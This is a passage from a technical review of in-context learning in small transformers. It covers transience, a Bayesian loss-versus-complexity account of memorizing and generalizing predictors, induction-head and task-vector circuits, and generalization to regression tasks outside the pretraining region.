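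Two tests separated these methods. In one, the prompt showed two characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so only copying could work. In the other, no earlier drawing in the prompt matched the last one, so only recall could work. Accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the recall test slowly climbed and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

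This appearance and later loss of the ability to solve unseen tasks is called transience. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 raised the ability's peak and made its decline more gradual. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak, but with an extreme imbalance copying never emerged. Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate as shallow ones. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether. They ran only two random seeds per experiment, though transience also appeared when they replaced the drawings with word vectors from language models.

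### Measuring which predictor a network resembles

Wurgaft and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of why the general method comes first and can later fade. They studied three settings, each with a list of D tasks drawn from a wider distribution.

| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of several ball types | Averages the listed urns, weighted by how well each explains the balls drawn so far | Counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count and rescales |
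| Linear regression | A vector of weights | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Compares the new item with every stored item and ignores the prompt | Compares it with the items in the prompt and copies the label of the closest matches |

The urns extend the coin example to more than two outcomes, and the generalizing predictor is again the exact Bayesian predictor for a uniform prior. The classification setting is a simplified version of the drawing experiment. Its prompt shows noisy copies of listed items and ends with a new noisy copy of one of them.

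To measure which predictor a network resembles, Wurgaft and colleagues compare its forecasts with those of both. Write h for the network, M for the memorizing predictor, G for the generalizing one, and d for the distance between two sets of forecasts. The relative distance is

½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

The relative distance is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor (G) and 1 if it matches the memorizing one (M). If the two predictors are 0.10 apart, and the network is 0.02 from G and 0.08 from M, the relative distance is 0.2. The measure assumes that the network lies roughly on a line between the two predictors. It would be misleading for a network that did something else entirely, so the absolute distances were also checked.

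Small transformers were trained on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks, mostly for 100,000 steps. In all three settings, networks trained on short lists resembled the memorizing predictor almost from the start. With intermediate lists, they first came close to the generalizing predictor and then shifted toward the memorizing one. With long lists, they often stayed close to the generalizing predictor for the whole run.

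### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat pretraining itself as a Bayesian comparison between two hypotheses, M and G. The training sequences are the evidence, and the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio.

For an ideal learner, each training sequence adds evidence for the memorizing predictor equal, on average, to the difference between the two predictors' losses. In the two-coin case this is 2.29 bits per sequence of 256 tosses, so after ten sequences the evidence alone would favour the memorizing predictor by about eight million to one. Real networks take far longer to memorize, and the theory needs two further assumptions to explain why.

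The first concerns the speed of learning. After N training steps, a network's loss typically exceeds its final value by about A/N^α, which is a power law. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess over the run and divide the total by the loss that an ideal Bayesian would remove in one update. The result is an effective amount of data, γN^(1−α), which grows more slowly than N. If α is 0.5, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence. They treat γ as a constant, although in their derivation it depends somewhat on the predictor's loss.

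The second assumption is that training favours simple predictors. The prior probability of a predictor Q is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is its complexity in bits and β sets how heavily complexity counts. The generalizing predictor is a short formula however many tasks there are, but the memorizing predictor has to store every task. Storing 256 tasks, each a vector of eight 32-bit numbers, takes about 65,000 bits. The prior odds against the memorizing predictor would then be about 2^65,000 to one with β = 1, but only 2^256 to one with β = 0.5.

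Putting the two assumptions together gives

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β),

where η is the log odds in favour of memorizing and ΔL is the average loss that memorizing saves on training sequences. The predicted forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M and the rest on G.

The evidence term grows throughout training, but the complexity term stays fixed. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 10, ΔL = 0.01 and the complexity term is 20:

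| Training steps | Evidence term | Complexity term | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.00005 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.99995 |

So the general method comes first because it is simpler, and it fades because evidence for the better-fitting method keeps accumulating. The time of the switch is the value of N at which the two terms are equal:

N\* = [ln 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

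A longer list delays the switch because it makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, ΔL. If a longer list doubled the complexity term and halved ΔL in the example, the switch would come after 640,000 steps instead of 40,000. The theory therefore predicts that the time to transience grows faster than the number of tasks. It could also explain the threshold in regression, because for very long lists ΔL is so small that the switch may come long after any practical training run would end.

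The formula may also help explain why a penalty on large weights preserves the general method. Complexity enters the formula only once, through the prior, so enough data can outweigh it. But a weight penalty applies at every training step, so if storing the list requires larger weights, the penalty for storing it does not fade as training continues.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ for each combination of network size, prompt length and task dimension. Each combination had a grid of list lengths and training times, and they used 80% of the grid for fitting and held out the other 20%. They did this for 72 grids, each with 11 training runs. Fitting a separate weight for every condition would have required more than 900 numbers on many of the grids.

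The three-parameter formula closely predicted the networks' forecasts on both fitted and held-out conditions. It explained 97% of the variation in regression on average, agreed with the network 92% of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Its weight on the memorizing predictor also correlated at 0.98 or more with the measured relative distance, although it had not been fitted to that distance. Removing any of the three parameters worsened the fit. Without β the preference for simplicity was much too strong, and without α the formula predicted that the networks would memorize far sooner than they did.

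The held-out conditions came from the same grids as the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation. Predicting the time to transience is a harder test. For the urns, the observed times grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. To see the switch with more urns, Wurgaft and colleagues had to lower the learning rate during training and extend the runs to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. In these two cases, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula predicted.

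The theory does not cover the start of training. An untrained network doesn't match the generalizing predictor, and regression networks often begin by predicting the mean whatever the prompt contains. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore applied the formula only after some mixture of M and G described the network well, using a cut-off they chose by judgement. They also fitted it only to forecasts on sequences from listed tasks. The main question about transience is how the network predicts on unlisted tasks, which they measured separately but did not include in the fit.

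### Code length as a measure of complexity

The least secure part of the theory is its measure of complexity. In principle, K(Q) is the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor Q, but no algorithm can find that length in general. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore compressed the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored table of tasks, using four standard programs and kept the smallest result.

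The length of a Python program or table may not reflect how easily a transformer can learn or store it. In classification with 16-dimensional items, the networks memorized short lists much more readily than the formula predicted. The compressed programs were about the same size, but storing a few items was evidently easier than learning to copy. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those three grids, which restored most of the fit. The adjustment is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

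The fitted value of β also fell as they widened the networks' feed-forward layers, and wider networks memorized more. This makes sense if large networks can store tables easily, but the theory does not derive β from the architecture. Carroll and colleagues had reached a similar formula for the posterior odds, using a complexity measure that does depend on the architecture. But Wurgaft and colleagues point out that Carroll's group could not estimate this measure directly for the two Bayesian predictors, so their account remained qualitative.

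Turnbull and Simon's experiment, in which the fourth cumulant of the task list controlled memorization, raises a further difficulty for the formula. Their lists were equally long, so the stored tables would compress to nearly the same size, and memorizing probably reduced the loss by similar amounts. The networks should therefore have switched at similar times under the formula, but they did not. How easily gradient descent can learn a list evidently depends on more than the number of bits in it.

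### General methods that arrive late

In some problems the order is reversed, and the network memorizes first and generalizes later, which is called delayed generalization or grokking. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) studied this with modular arithmetic. In each task, z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. The prompt gives triples (x, y, z), and the network has to infer a and b. A short program could do this by trying every possible pair, yet a transformer may need long training to find a general method, so code length again seems a poor guide to what a network learns first.

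Qchohi and Rossi trained six-layer transformers on 32 to 512 such rules and estimated their epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the forecasts would vary across plausible settings of the weights. It dropped sharply in the networks trained on 256 or 512 rules, the same ones that solved unseen rules accurately on familiar inputs. Networks solved unseen rules on unseen inputs only with the largest numbers of tasks and a suitable share of the inputs in training. During training, the uncertainty peaked before accuracy rose. Since measuring it requires no correct answers, Qchohi and Rossi propose it as a sign that a network is about to generalize. But it is uncertainty about the weights, not the posterior over tasks given a prompt, and a low value does not guarantee a correct forecast.

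They explain the delay with a much simpler model, ordinary linear regression with d weights and n examples. Some directions in the space of weights vary little in the training data, so training corrects them slowly. These directions contribute little to the training error but count fully towards the error on new data. With a weak prior, the delay between the peaks in uncertainty on training data and on new data is approximately proportional to

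ln[1/(1 − √λ)] / (1 − √λ)², where λ = d/n.

Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.81 with n fixed makes the delay about 83 times longer. This model has no competing memorizing method, so it can explain why generalization comes late but not why a network would later lose it.

### Models with exact solutions

Other simplified models let us calculate the effects of prompt length and the amount of data, which the two-predictor formula includes only through its fitted constants. For d-dimensional inputs, the linear-attention model of Lu and Letey has about d² weights to learn, and pretraining reduces to a large linear regression with an exact solution.

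Three quantities must grow with the input dimension d. The number of examples in the prompt must be proportional to d, because they have to determine d unknowns. The number of tasks must also be proportional to d for the network to learn how tasks vary in every direction. The number of pretraining sequences must be proportional to d², like the number of weights. Without a weight penalty, the error on both old and new tasks rises sharply when the number of sequences is almost exactly d² (about 10,000 for 100-dimensional inputs), then falls again with more data. Lu and Letey found the same quadratic scaling in experiments with nonlinear transformers.

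To measure generalization, they subtract the error on listed tasks from the error on new ones. With noiseless targets, long prompts and plentiful pretraining data, this gap, in units of the target variance, approaches 1 − k/d for k tasks in d dimensions when k is below d, and zero when k is above d. For example, fifty tasks in 100 dimensions leave a gap of 0.5, because fifty vectors span only half of the 100 directions and training supplies no information about how tasks vary in the other half.

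With too few tasks and no weight penalty, this model's error on new tasks can grow without limit as the training and test prompts include more examples. A weight penalty removes this divergence.

Lu and Letey solve only for the end of training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve for the course of training in a similar model with finite numbers of tasks, examples and dimensions. The training data determine a set of independent directions in weight space, each with its own rate Λ. The weight in each direction moves from zero towards its final value in proportion to 1 − e^(−Λt), so the directions with the largest rates settle first.

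In a worked example with ten input dimensions and 100 examples per prompt, training on ten tasks brought the training loss almost to its minimum, but the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 training tasks, both losses fell. Longer prompts also lowered the final loss on new tasks, and inputs with more dimensions required more training tasks.

This resembles transience but differs in two ways. With ten tasks, the loss on new tasks rose without first falling, so the network never had a general ability to lose. Each task also had a single prompt that stayed the same throughout training. The model's 110 weights are more than enough to fit ten prompts exactly, so it could memorize the prompts themselves, unlike the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues. The exact solutions therefore show how many tasks and examples a simple general method needs, but they don't yet explain why that method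 disappears in full transformers.

### What "non-Bayesian" means

Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above their threshold non-Bayesian, meaning that it isn't Bayesian when the prior is the set of training tasks. Ridge regression is still Bayesian under the wider Gaussian prior, so people disagree about the word only when they don't state which prior they mean.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that learning the general method can itself be the Bayes-optimal result of pretraining, if training favours simple predictors and uses data inefficiently. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under those assumptions. Their claim is about how training selects a predictor, whereas the original claim was about how a trained network uses its prompt.

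The two levels are not fully consistent, because the weights on M and G in their formula depend on the training data but not on the prompt. A full Bayesian unsure which prior was right would also update those weights within each prompt. Suppose M is the two-coin predictor, G has the uniform prior, and each starts with a weight of one half. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the evidence favours G by more than 8,000 to one, so the full Bayesian gives heads a probability of about 0.6. An average with fixed weights gives about 0.7, and more tosses in the same proportion would not change that. Prompts from unlisted tasks could distinguish these two kinds of averaging, but the formula's fit to listed tasks does not.

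### Whether the account can fail

The Bayesian account is in one sense impossible to refute if any departure from one prior counts as evidence for another. A network's forecasts imply a probability for every possible sequence, and a prior could contain that distribution as its only hypothesis. Bayes' rule would then reproduce the network's forecasts exactly, whatever they were. We therefore learn nothing about a network by calling it Bayesian under some prior if we place no limit on the hypotheses.

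The claim can be tested once the hypotheses are fixed, even if the prior over them is not. If every hypothesis is a coin, the order of the tosses cannot affect the forecast. If a network forecasts differently after heads-tails than after tails-heads, and the difference is too large to be approximation error, its forecasts do not match any prior over coins. A head also cannot lower the forecast probability of another head, because it shifts the posterior towards coins that are more likely to land heads. For sources in which each token depends only on the previous one, Aswadi and colleagues give the corresponding condition that two sequences with the same first token and the same counts of each transition must have the same probability.

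Fixing the prior as well allows more precise tests. Feder and Urbanke calculated the lasting regret on scrambled labels from the test sources alone, and the transformers came close to it. They could have failed, as the networks of Dalal and colleagues did when the symbols' circular order changed with every sequence. The theory of training would clearly fail if a network memorized a long list sooner than a short one under the same conditions, or if no mixture of M and G could match a network's forecasts. The results on modular arithmetic and the fourth cumulant already count against code length as the measure of complexity, but not against the broader idea that training balances loss against some difficulty of learning.

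### The prior a network acts on

We can also estimate a network's prior without first choosing between M and G. Aswadi and colleagues recovered priors and posteriors from long continuations, applying this method to urns, linear regression and ten-state Markov chains. For regression, they supplied random inputs, let the network generate the targets, and fitted a weight vector to each completed sequence.

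When the training list held only eight tasks for urns and regression, or four for Markov chains, the recovered priors were close to that list. On prompts from listed tasks, the recovered posteriors were close to those of the memorizing predictor, though less so for Markov chains. As the list grew, the posteriors moved towards those of the generalizing predictor. With lists of intermediate length, they first approached the generalizing posterior during training and then moved to the memorizing one. Transience therefore appears in the beliefs implied by a network's long continuations as well as in its next predictions. For the urns, the change with list length showed in the recovered posterior but not in a comparison of next-ball forecasts at the same prompt length.

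When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression network trained on eight tasks a prompt from a task outside those eight, the posterior they recovered matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the generalizing one. The network may do something different on such prompts, or the recovery method may not be valid for them. The method requires the network's own continuations to eventually behave like draws from a single fixed task, where order does not matter, and a trained network may violate this condition. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. Others have tried to check similar conditions in a large prior-fitted network, but their results were inconclusive because the check requires an enormous number of samples.

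## The circuits that recognize known tasks and estimate new ones

Some early studies of how transformers compute in-context predictions focused on linear regression. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can use an example in its prompt to take a step of gradient descent on the ridge regression objective. The step updates an estimate of the regression weights w held in the activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a trained layer of simplified attention had the same loss as one step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that full transformers converge faster than gradient descent. On this view, Zhao writes, a network may learn an optimizer as well as an estimator.

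These accounts describe how a network could estimate a new task, but not how it recognizes a stored one. Gibson and colleagues studied both abilities in a network small enough to analyze part by part.

### Four strategies for ten symbols

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that Gibson and colleagues built on. A two-layer transformer trains on a fixed list of K ten-symbol Markov chains, each with a randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues use training sequences of up to 256 symbols, and each layer of their transformer has one attention head followed by one feed-forward block.

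A predictor can match the prompt to a chain on the list or estimate probabilities from the prompt alone. Either method can use counts of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. Suppose a prompt of 200 symbols contains 30 Bs and ends in A. A has occurred 20 times before, and B followed it 9 of those times.

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol generalizing | (Bs + 1) / (symbols + 10) = 31/210 | 0.15 |
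| Pair generalizing | (Bs after A + 1) / (earlier As + 10) = 10/30 | 0.33 |
| Single-symbol memorizing | Symbol frequencies leave two stored chains equally likely, one with a 0.4 chance of B after A and one with 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Pair memorizing | The transitions in the prompt leave only the first of these chains | 0.40 |

Pair memorizing is the Bayes-optimal predictor when chains come from the list, and pair generalizing is optimal when they come from the distribution that produced the list. Recognizing a chain takes less evidence than estimating one. With 128 chains, pair memorizing comes close to its lowest loss after about 100 symbols, while pair generalizing needs about 10,000 to do nearly as well.

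Gibson and colleagues compared the network's forecasts with those of all four strategies throughout training, on both listed and new chains. The forecasts almost always resembled one of the four. At first, the network used single-symbol generalizing however long the list was. With a short list, it moved on to single-symbol memorizing and then gradually to pair memorizing. With a long list, it jumped abruptly to pair generalizing. With lists of intermediate length, it made the same jump but later drifted to pair memorizing, which is another case of transience. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the jump from single symbols to pairs in transformers trained on chains drawn from a distribution.

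A network can also mix strategies. Park and colleagues modeled a network's forecasts as a weighted average of the four strategies' forecasts, fitting the weights using only sequences from listed chains. The same weights then predicted how the network's performance on new chains rose and fell during training.

### The induction head

Pair generalizing requires the network to find out what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. It does this with an induction head, a circuit that spans both attention layers:

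1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and copies that symbol into a separate part of its own vector. A position that holds B after an A now carries both symbols.
2. In the second layer, the last position, which holds A, attends to every position whose copied symbol is also A.
3. It averages the symbols at those positions. In the example above, B receives a weight of 9/20.

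*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the output as the number of times B followed A, divided by the number of times anything followed A. A feed-forward block can then add the small correction for limited data. The calculation does not depend on the list of training chains, so it works equally well on new chains. In Gibson and colleagues' trained network, the first feed-forward block also recodes each pair before it reaches the second attention layer, although the calculation does not require this.

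To explain why the circuit forms suddenly, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a model in which two quantities matter: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Both start at zero, where the model can only count single symbols. Two weak correlations in the data push them up. One is that a random ten-symbol chain returns to the symbol from two steps earlier about 10.8% of the time on average, instead of 10%, so the symbol before the current one helps slightly in predicting the next. The two quantities grow slowly, with little effect on the loss, until attention becomes selective and the loss drops.

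When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation from the data, attention to the previous symbol grew as their theory predicted, with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it. The theory also predicts how the delay depends on sequence length. That prediction held for simpler networks but failed for the main network's method of encoding positions.

### The task-vector circuit

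Pair memorizing begins in the same way, with each position collecting the symbol before it. The second attention layer then does something different. It makes no search for matches and spreads its attention over the whole prompt. Gibson and colleagues describe the circuit in three parts:

- **Encoder.** The first feed-forward block turns each neighbouring pair into a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
- **Pool.** The second attention layer averages these vectors over the prompt. They call the average, φ, a task vector.
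- **Decoder.** The second feed-forward block combines φ with the current symbol to produce the forecast.

In symbols,

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and forecast = ψ(sₙ, φ),

where ψ is the function that the decoder computes. The stored chains are in the decoder's weights, and φ selects among them.

The encoder λ has to be nonlinear. If it added a vector for the first symbol of each pair to a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. The prompts AAAABBBB and ABABABAB would then get almost the same task vector, even though A is usually followed by A in the first prompt and always by B in the second. Attention only takes weighted averages of linearly transformed vectors, so this circuit needs the feed-forward block.

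### Cutting connections and transplanting vectors

Gibson and colleagues found these circuits by cutting the network's connections one at a time. Every block adds its output to the vector at each position, and later blocks read the sum, so the researchers could treat each contribution as a separate connection, giving 23 in all. To cut a connection, they replaced what it carried with its average over 512 sequences, which removes whatever is specific to one sequence. They then measured how much the network's forecasts changed, using KL divergence.

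They kept the connections with large effects and cut all the others at once. After a few adjustments, the reduced networks gave forecasts reasonably close to those of the original networks. Cutting any remaining connection made the forecasts worse, and restoring a cut one helped little. This worked for memorizing in a network trained on 32 chains and for generalizing in one trained on 1,024. For the memorizing networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the reduced circuit performed poorly until they restored many more connections, so the three-part description is incomplete for those networks.

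To test the task vector's role directly, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain, saved the task vectors, and inserted them while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current symbol of the second sequence. So the task vector determines which chain the network uses, and the current symbol reaches the decoder by a separate route. This transplant also worked with 64 and 128 chains.

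### Evidence for a posterior

The transplant does not show what the task vector contains. It could hold the probabilities of the stored chains or a compressed count of pairs from which the decoder identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to read the chain's identity from the vector and another to read the pair statistics. For comparison, they built artificial task vectors optimized for each purpose.

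The network's vectors revealed the chain's identity better than vectors optimized for pair statistics did, unless the list was too long for the network's width. They revealed pair statistics less well than vectors optimized for identity did. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the task vector represents the posterior over stored chains. The vector's estimated information about the chain's identity also rose during training towards the maximum of 5 bits for 32 chains.

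*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) compares internal task weights with exact posteriors more directly, in networks trained on only three tasks, which were loaded dice, regression vectors or Markov chains. The paper defines a task vector slightly differently, as the average activation on long prompts from one task minus the average over all tasks. It expresses the network's activation at each position as a weighted average of the three task vectors. In the middle layers, the weights closely followed the exact posterior as the prompt grew.

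They then replaced these weights with random ones. For Markov chains, the network's forecasts moved toward those implied by the new weights, with the KL divergence between the two falling from 0.23 to 0.06. The weights therefore influence the forecasts.

In a further experiment, three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks made up the rest. When there were many rare tasks, the network handled new tasks using activations almost at right angles to the three task vectors. Erasing the task-vector directions in the Markov-chain network removed all of its in-context improvement on the common chains but only 13% of its improvement on new ones. Erasing a different set of directions removed 99.6% of the improvement on new chains and 2% on the common ones. One network can therefore recognize some tasks and estimate others, using largely separate parts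 of its activations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that finding these directions does not explain how the network generalizes.

### The first threshold: a race between circuits

The first threshold, K₁\*, is about 94 chains in the main network of Gibson and colleagues. Below it, an induction head never forms. Their explanation is that an induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. With few chains, single-symbol memorizing develops first and prevents the induction head from forming.

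A simple model shows how an early lead can decide the outcome. Suppose the forecast is

ϑ × (forecast of circuit a) + (1 − ϑ) × (forecast of circuit b),

where training adjusts ϑ towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gradient that reaches circuit a is multiplied by ϑ. If b takes an early lead and ϑ falls to 0.1, a receives only a small part of the learning signal, even if it would eventually have been the better predictor. Nguyen and Reddy had proposed a similar race between largely independent circuits in classification.

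Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the speed of each circuit:

| Change | Effect on the race | Effect on K₁\* |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the gradient for attention to the previous symbol to a tenth | Slows the induction head | About twice as high |
| Tell the decoder which chain produced the sequence | Speeds up memorizing | About ten times as high |

The gradient change did not alter which predictors the network could represent, so a storage limit cannot explain why the threshold moved. The competition is therefore the best-supported part of their account of the thresholds.

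The value of 94 is specific to this network and problem. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed about 16 times as many chains before pair generalizing appeared. They suggest that wider networks memorize faster. With two symbols instead of ten, pair generalizing almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

### The second threshold: a limit on storage

Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first, but pair memorizing eventually replaces it, as the loss-complexity account would also predict. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the middle phase lasts, from the sudden drop in loss until the training loss falls below that of pair generalizing. Only a network that has memorized something about the list can cross that line. Apart from a linear offset in their fit, the duration follows

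Δτ ∝ (K₂\* − K)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and K₂\* ≈ 7,000.

By this law, the middle phase lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, because 4,000 is half as far from K₂\*. With 6,000 chains it would last 36 times as long as with 1,000, and at K₂\* the formula gives an infinite duration.

A second estimate came from counting memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was below the loss from pair generalizing by more than normal fluctuations would explain. Beyond about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of its list, and the share shrank as the list grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are extrapolations.

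To investigate their hypothesis that storage fails above K₂\*, the researchers built a stripped-down model with only the encoder, the average and the decoder. When they removed one of the decoder's two hidden layers, memorizing lost its advantage at about a tenth as many chains. Changing the encoder's depth had little effect. The difficulty in this model is evidently more in retrieving the right transition probabilities than in working out which chain the prompt came from. Nobody has shown directly that the same bottleneck sets K₂\* in the full transformer.

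Yan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the shift to generalizing in their networks to limited data per task rather than limited capacity. The rare tasks shared a fixed part of the training data, so adding more of them left less data for each. When they kept the amount per task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. A wider network or longer training only postponed it. The two findings are compatible if Yan and colleagues were observing networks that had not yet trained long enough to memorize. A true storage limit would stay fixed however long training continued, and neither group reports observing one.

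### When a task vector can generalize

The task-vector circuit can generalize as well as memorize. In the simplified model of Gibson and colleagues, it generalized almost as well as the exact pair-generalizing predictor, but this required enough different training chains and a task vector with about 100 dimensions. A vector that size can hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities, so the decoder could read the current symbol's row of probabilities directly from it.

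They found the same in the full transformer when they forced the second attention layer to average uniformly, which makes an induction head impossible. All four strategies appeared once the network's vectors had about 100 dimensions. The main network's vectors have only 64, so an induction head is the easier solution for it.

With few chains, the stripped-down model memorized even when its task vector had room for the whole table. The same circuit can implement either the memorizing or the generalizing predictor, depending on its size and the number of chains, so finding a task vector in a network does not show that the network selects among stored tasks.

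### What carries over to language models

Language models contain circuits similar to both of these. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers. Its evidence was strong for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that encode a task, such as naming a country's capital, and that attend mostly to the answers in the prompt's examples. Some of these heads also behave as induction heads.

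In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided the main function-vector heads were left intact. In most models above the smallest sizes, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for a different measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. Some of the disagreement over which circuit drives in-context learning therefore comes from using different measures. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and none changed in the other direction.

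A single task vector may not fully describe how these models represent a task. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tried to transplant tasks between prompts in the 28-layer language model Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the activations at one position never transferred the task, although a classifier could identify the task from those activations with 100% accuracy. Replacing the activations at all the example answers at once transferred the task in up to 96% of trials. So even if a classifier can identify the task from an activation, the model may not rely on that activation.

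That caution applies to Yan and colleagues' observational evidence from 12 pretrained models. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128, as a posterior might, but there was no exact posterior to compare it with. They also found that the account fails for one kind of task, even in a small transformer. When the hidden task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random symbols, the activations depended on the whole history of brackets, which no fixed task vector summarized.

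Gibson and colleagues suggest that larger models divide the work similarly, with early layers gathering evidence, middle layers pooling it into a task vector and later layers decoding that vector. This fits the broad pattern of specialization that others have reported, but it remains a hypothesis. No one has traced a counterpart to their complete encoder-pool-decoder circuit in a language model, and they measured K₁\* and estimated K₂\* only in small networks trained on Markov chains.

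## Tasks from regions left out of pretraining

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of pretraining tasks. Task diversity can also mean how widely the tasks spread over task space, which matters when the test tasks come from a region that pretraining left out.

### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on regression vectors drawn from a cap of the unit sphere in ten dimensions. The cap contains all vectors within an angle φ of the pole, so it covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°. They trained 12 networks, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each prompt had 50 examples and used a newly drawn vector, so there was no fixed list of vectors to memorize. They tested the networks on vectors from 5°-wide bands extending to the opposite pole and measured the squared error on the last target.

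Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low in every band and about the same at both poles, even though the opposite pole is 60° from the edge of a 120° cap. With noise of variance 0.25, this transition moved to about 135°. A repeat with new starting weights and newly drawn tasks gave consistent results. Even below the transition, networks trained on caps of 45° or more had partial success outside them.

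The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. But the share left out does not seem to determine the angle at which the transition occurs. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, and Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle. The angle was also about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. They have no theory that predicts it.

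### How close the Bayesian predictor can get

The Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap gives zero probability to every vector outside it, however long the prompt is. Its estimate of the task is the posterior mean, an average of cap vectors. This average lies in the cap's convex hull, the solid piece of the ball between the cap and the flat plane through its rim. Goddard and colleagues write that the average "must always be contained in" the cap, which is not quite right, because the average of points on a curved surface usually lies beneath the surface. For example, two vectors 60° from the pole on opposite sides average to a vector that points at the pole but is only half as long.

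The predictor must still fail far from the cap. A vector's height here is its coordinate along the axis through the poles, which runs from 1 at the pole to −1 at the opposite pole. Every vector in the cap has a height of at least cos φ, so the estimate, which is an average of them, does too. It therefore misses the opposite pole by at least 1 + cos φ. With standard Gaussian inputs, the predictor's squared error beyond the noise is at least (1 + cos φ)².

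| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere (ten dimensions) | Error of the nearest point in the hull | Error of the nearest vector on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Goddard and colleagues compare their networks with the nearest vector on the cap, which overstates the smallest error that an average of vectors on the cap could have. With noise and a long prompt, though, the posterior usually concentrates near one part of the cap, so their figure is more realistic than that minimum. Using the minimum instead would not change their main comparison. In a later experiment, they count a network as generalizing well to the far side if its squared error is below 0.04, and no average of vectors from a 120° or 135° cap can achieve that at the opposite pole.

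They conclude that the networks succeed outside the cap because they failed to fit the Bayesian predictor. The noisy experiment supports this, because noise makes every prompt possible under the prior, so the Bayesian prediction is always defined. Without noise, the conclusion does not follow. Ten independent examples then determine the task exactly, so a prompt from outside the cap soon fits no task in the prior, and the posterior is undefined. A network could therefore match the Bayesian predictor on every prompt that training can produce and still succeed on prompts from outside the cap.

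### Short prompts, shorter vectors and fewer tasks

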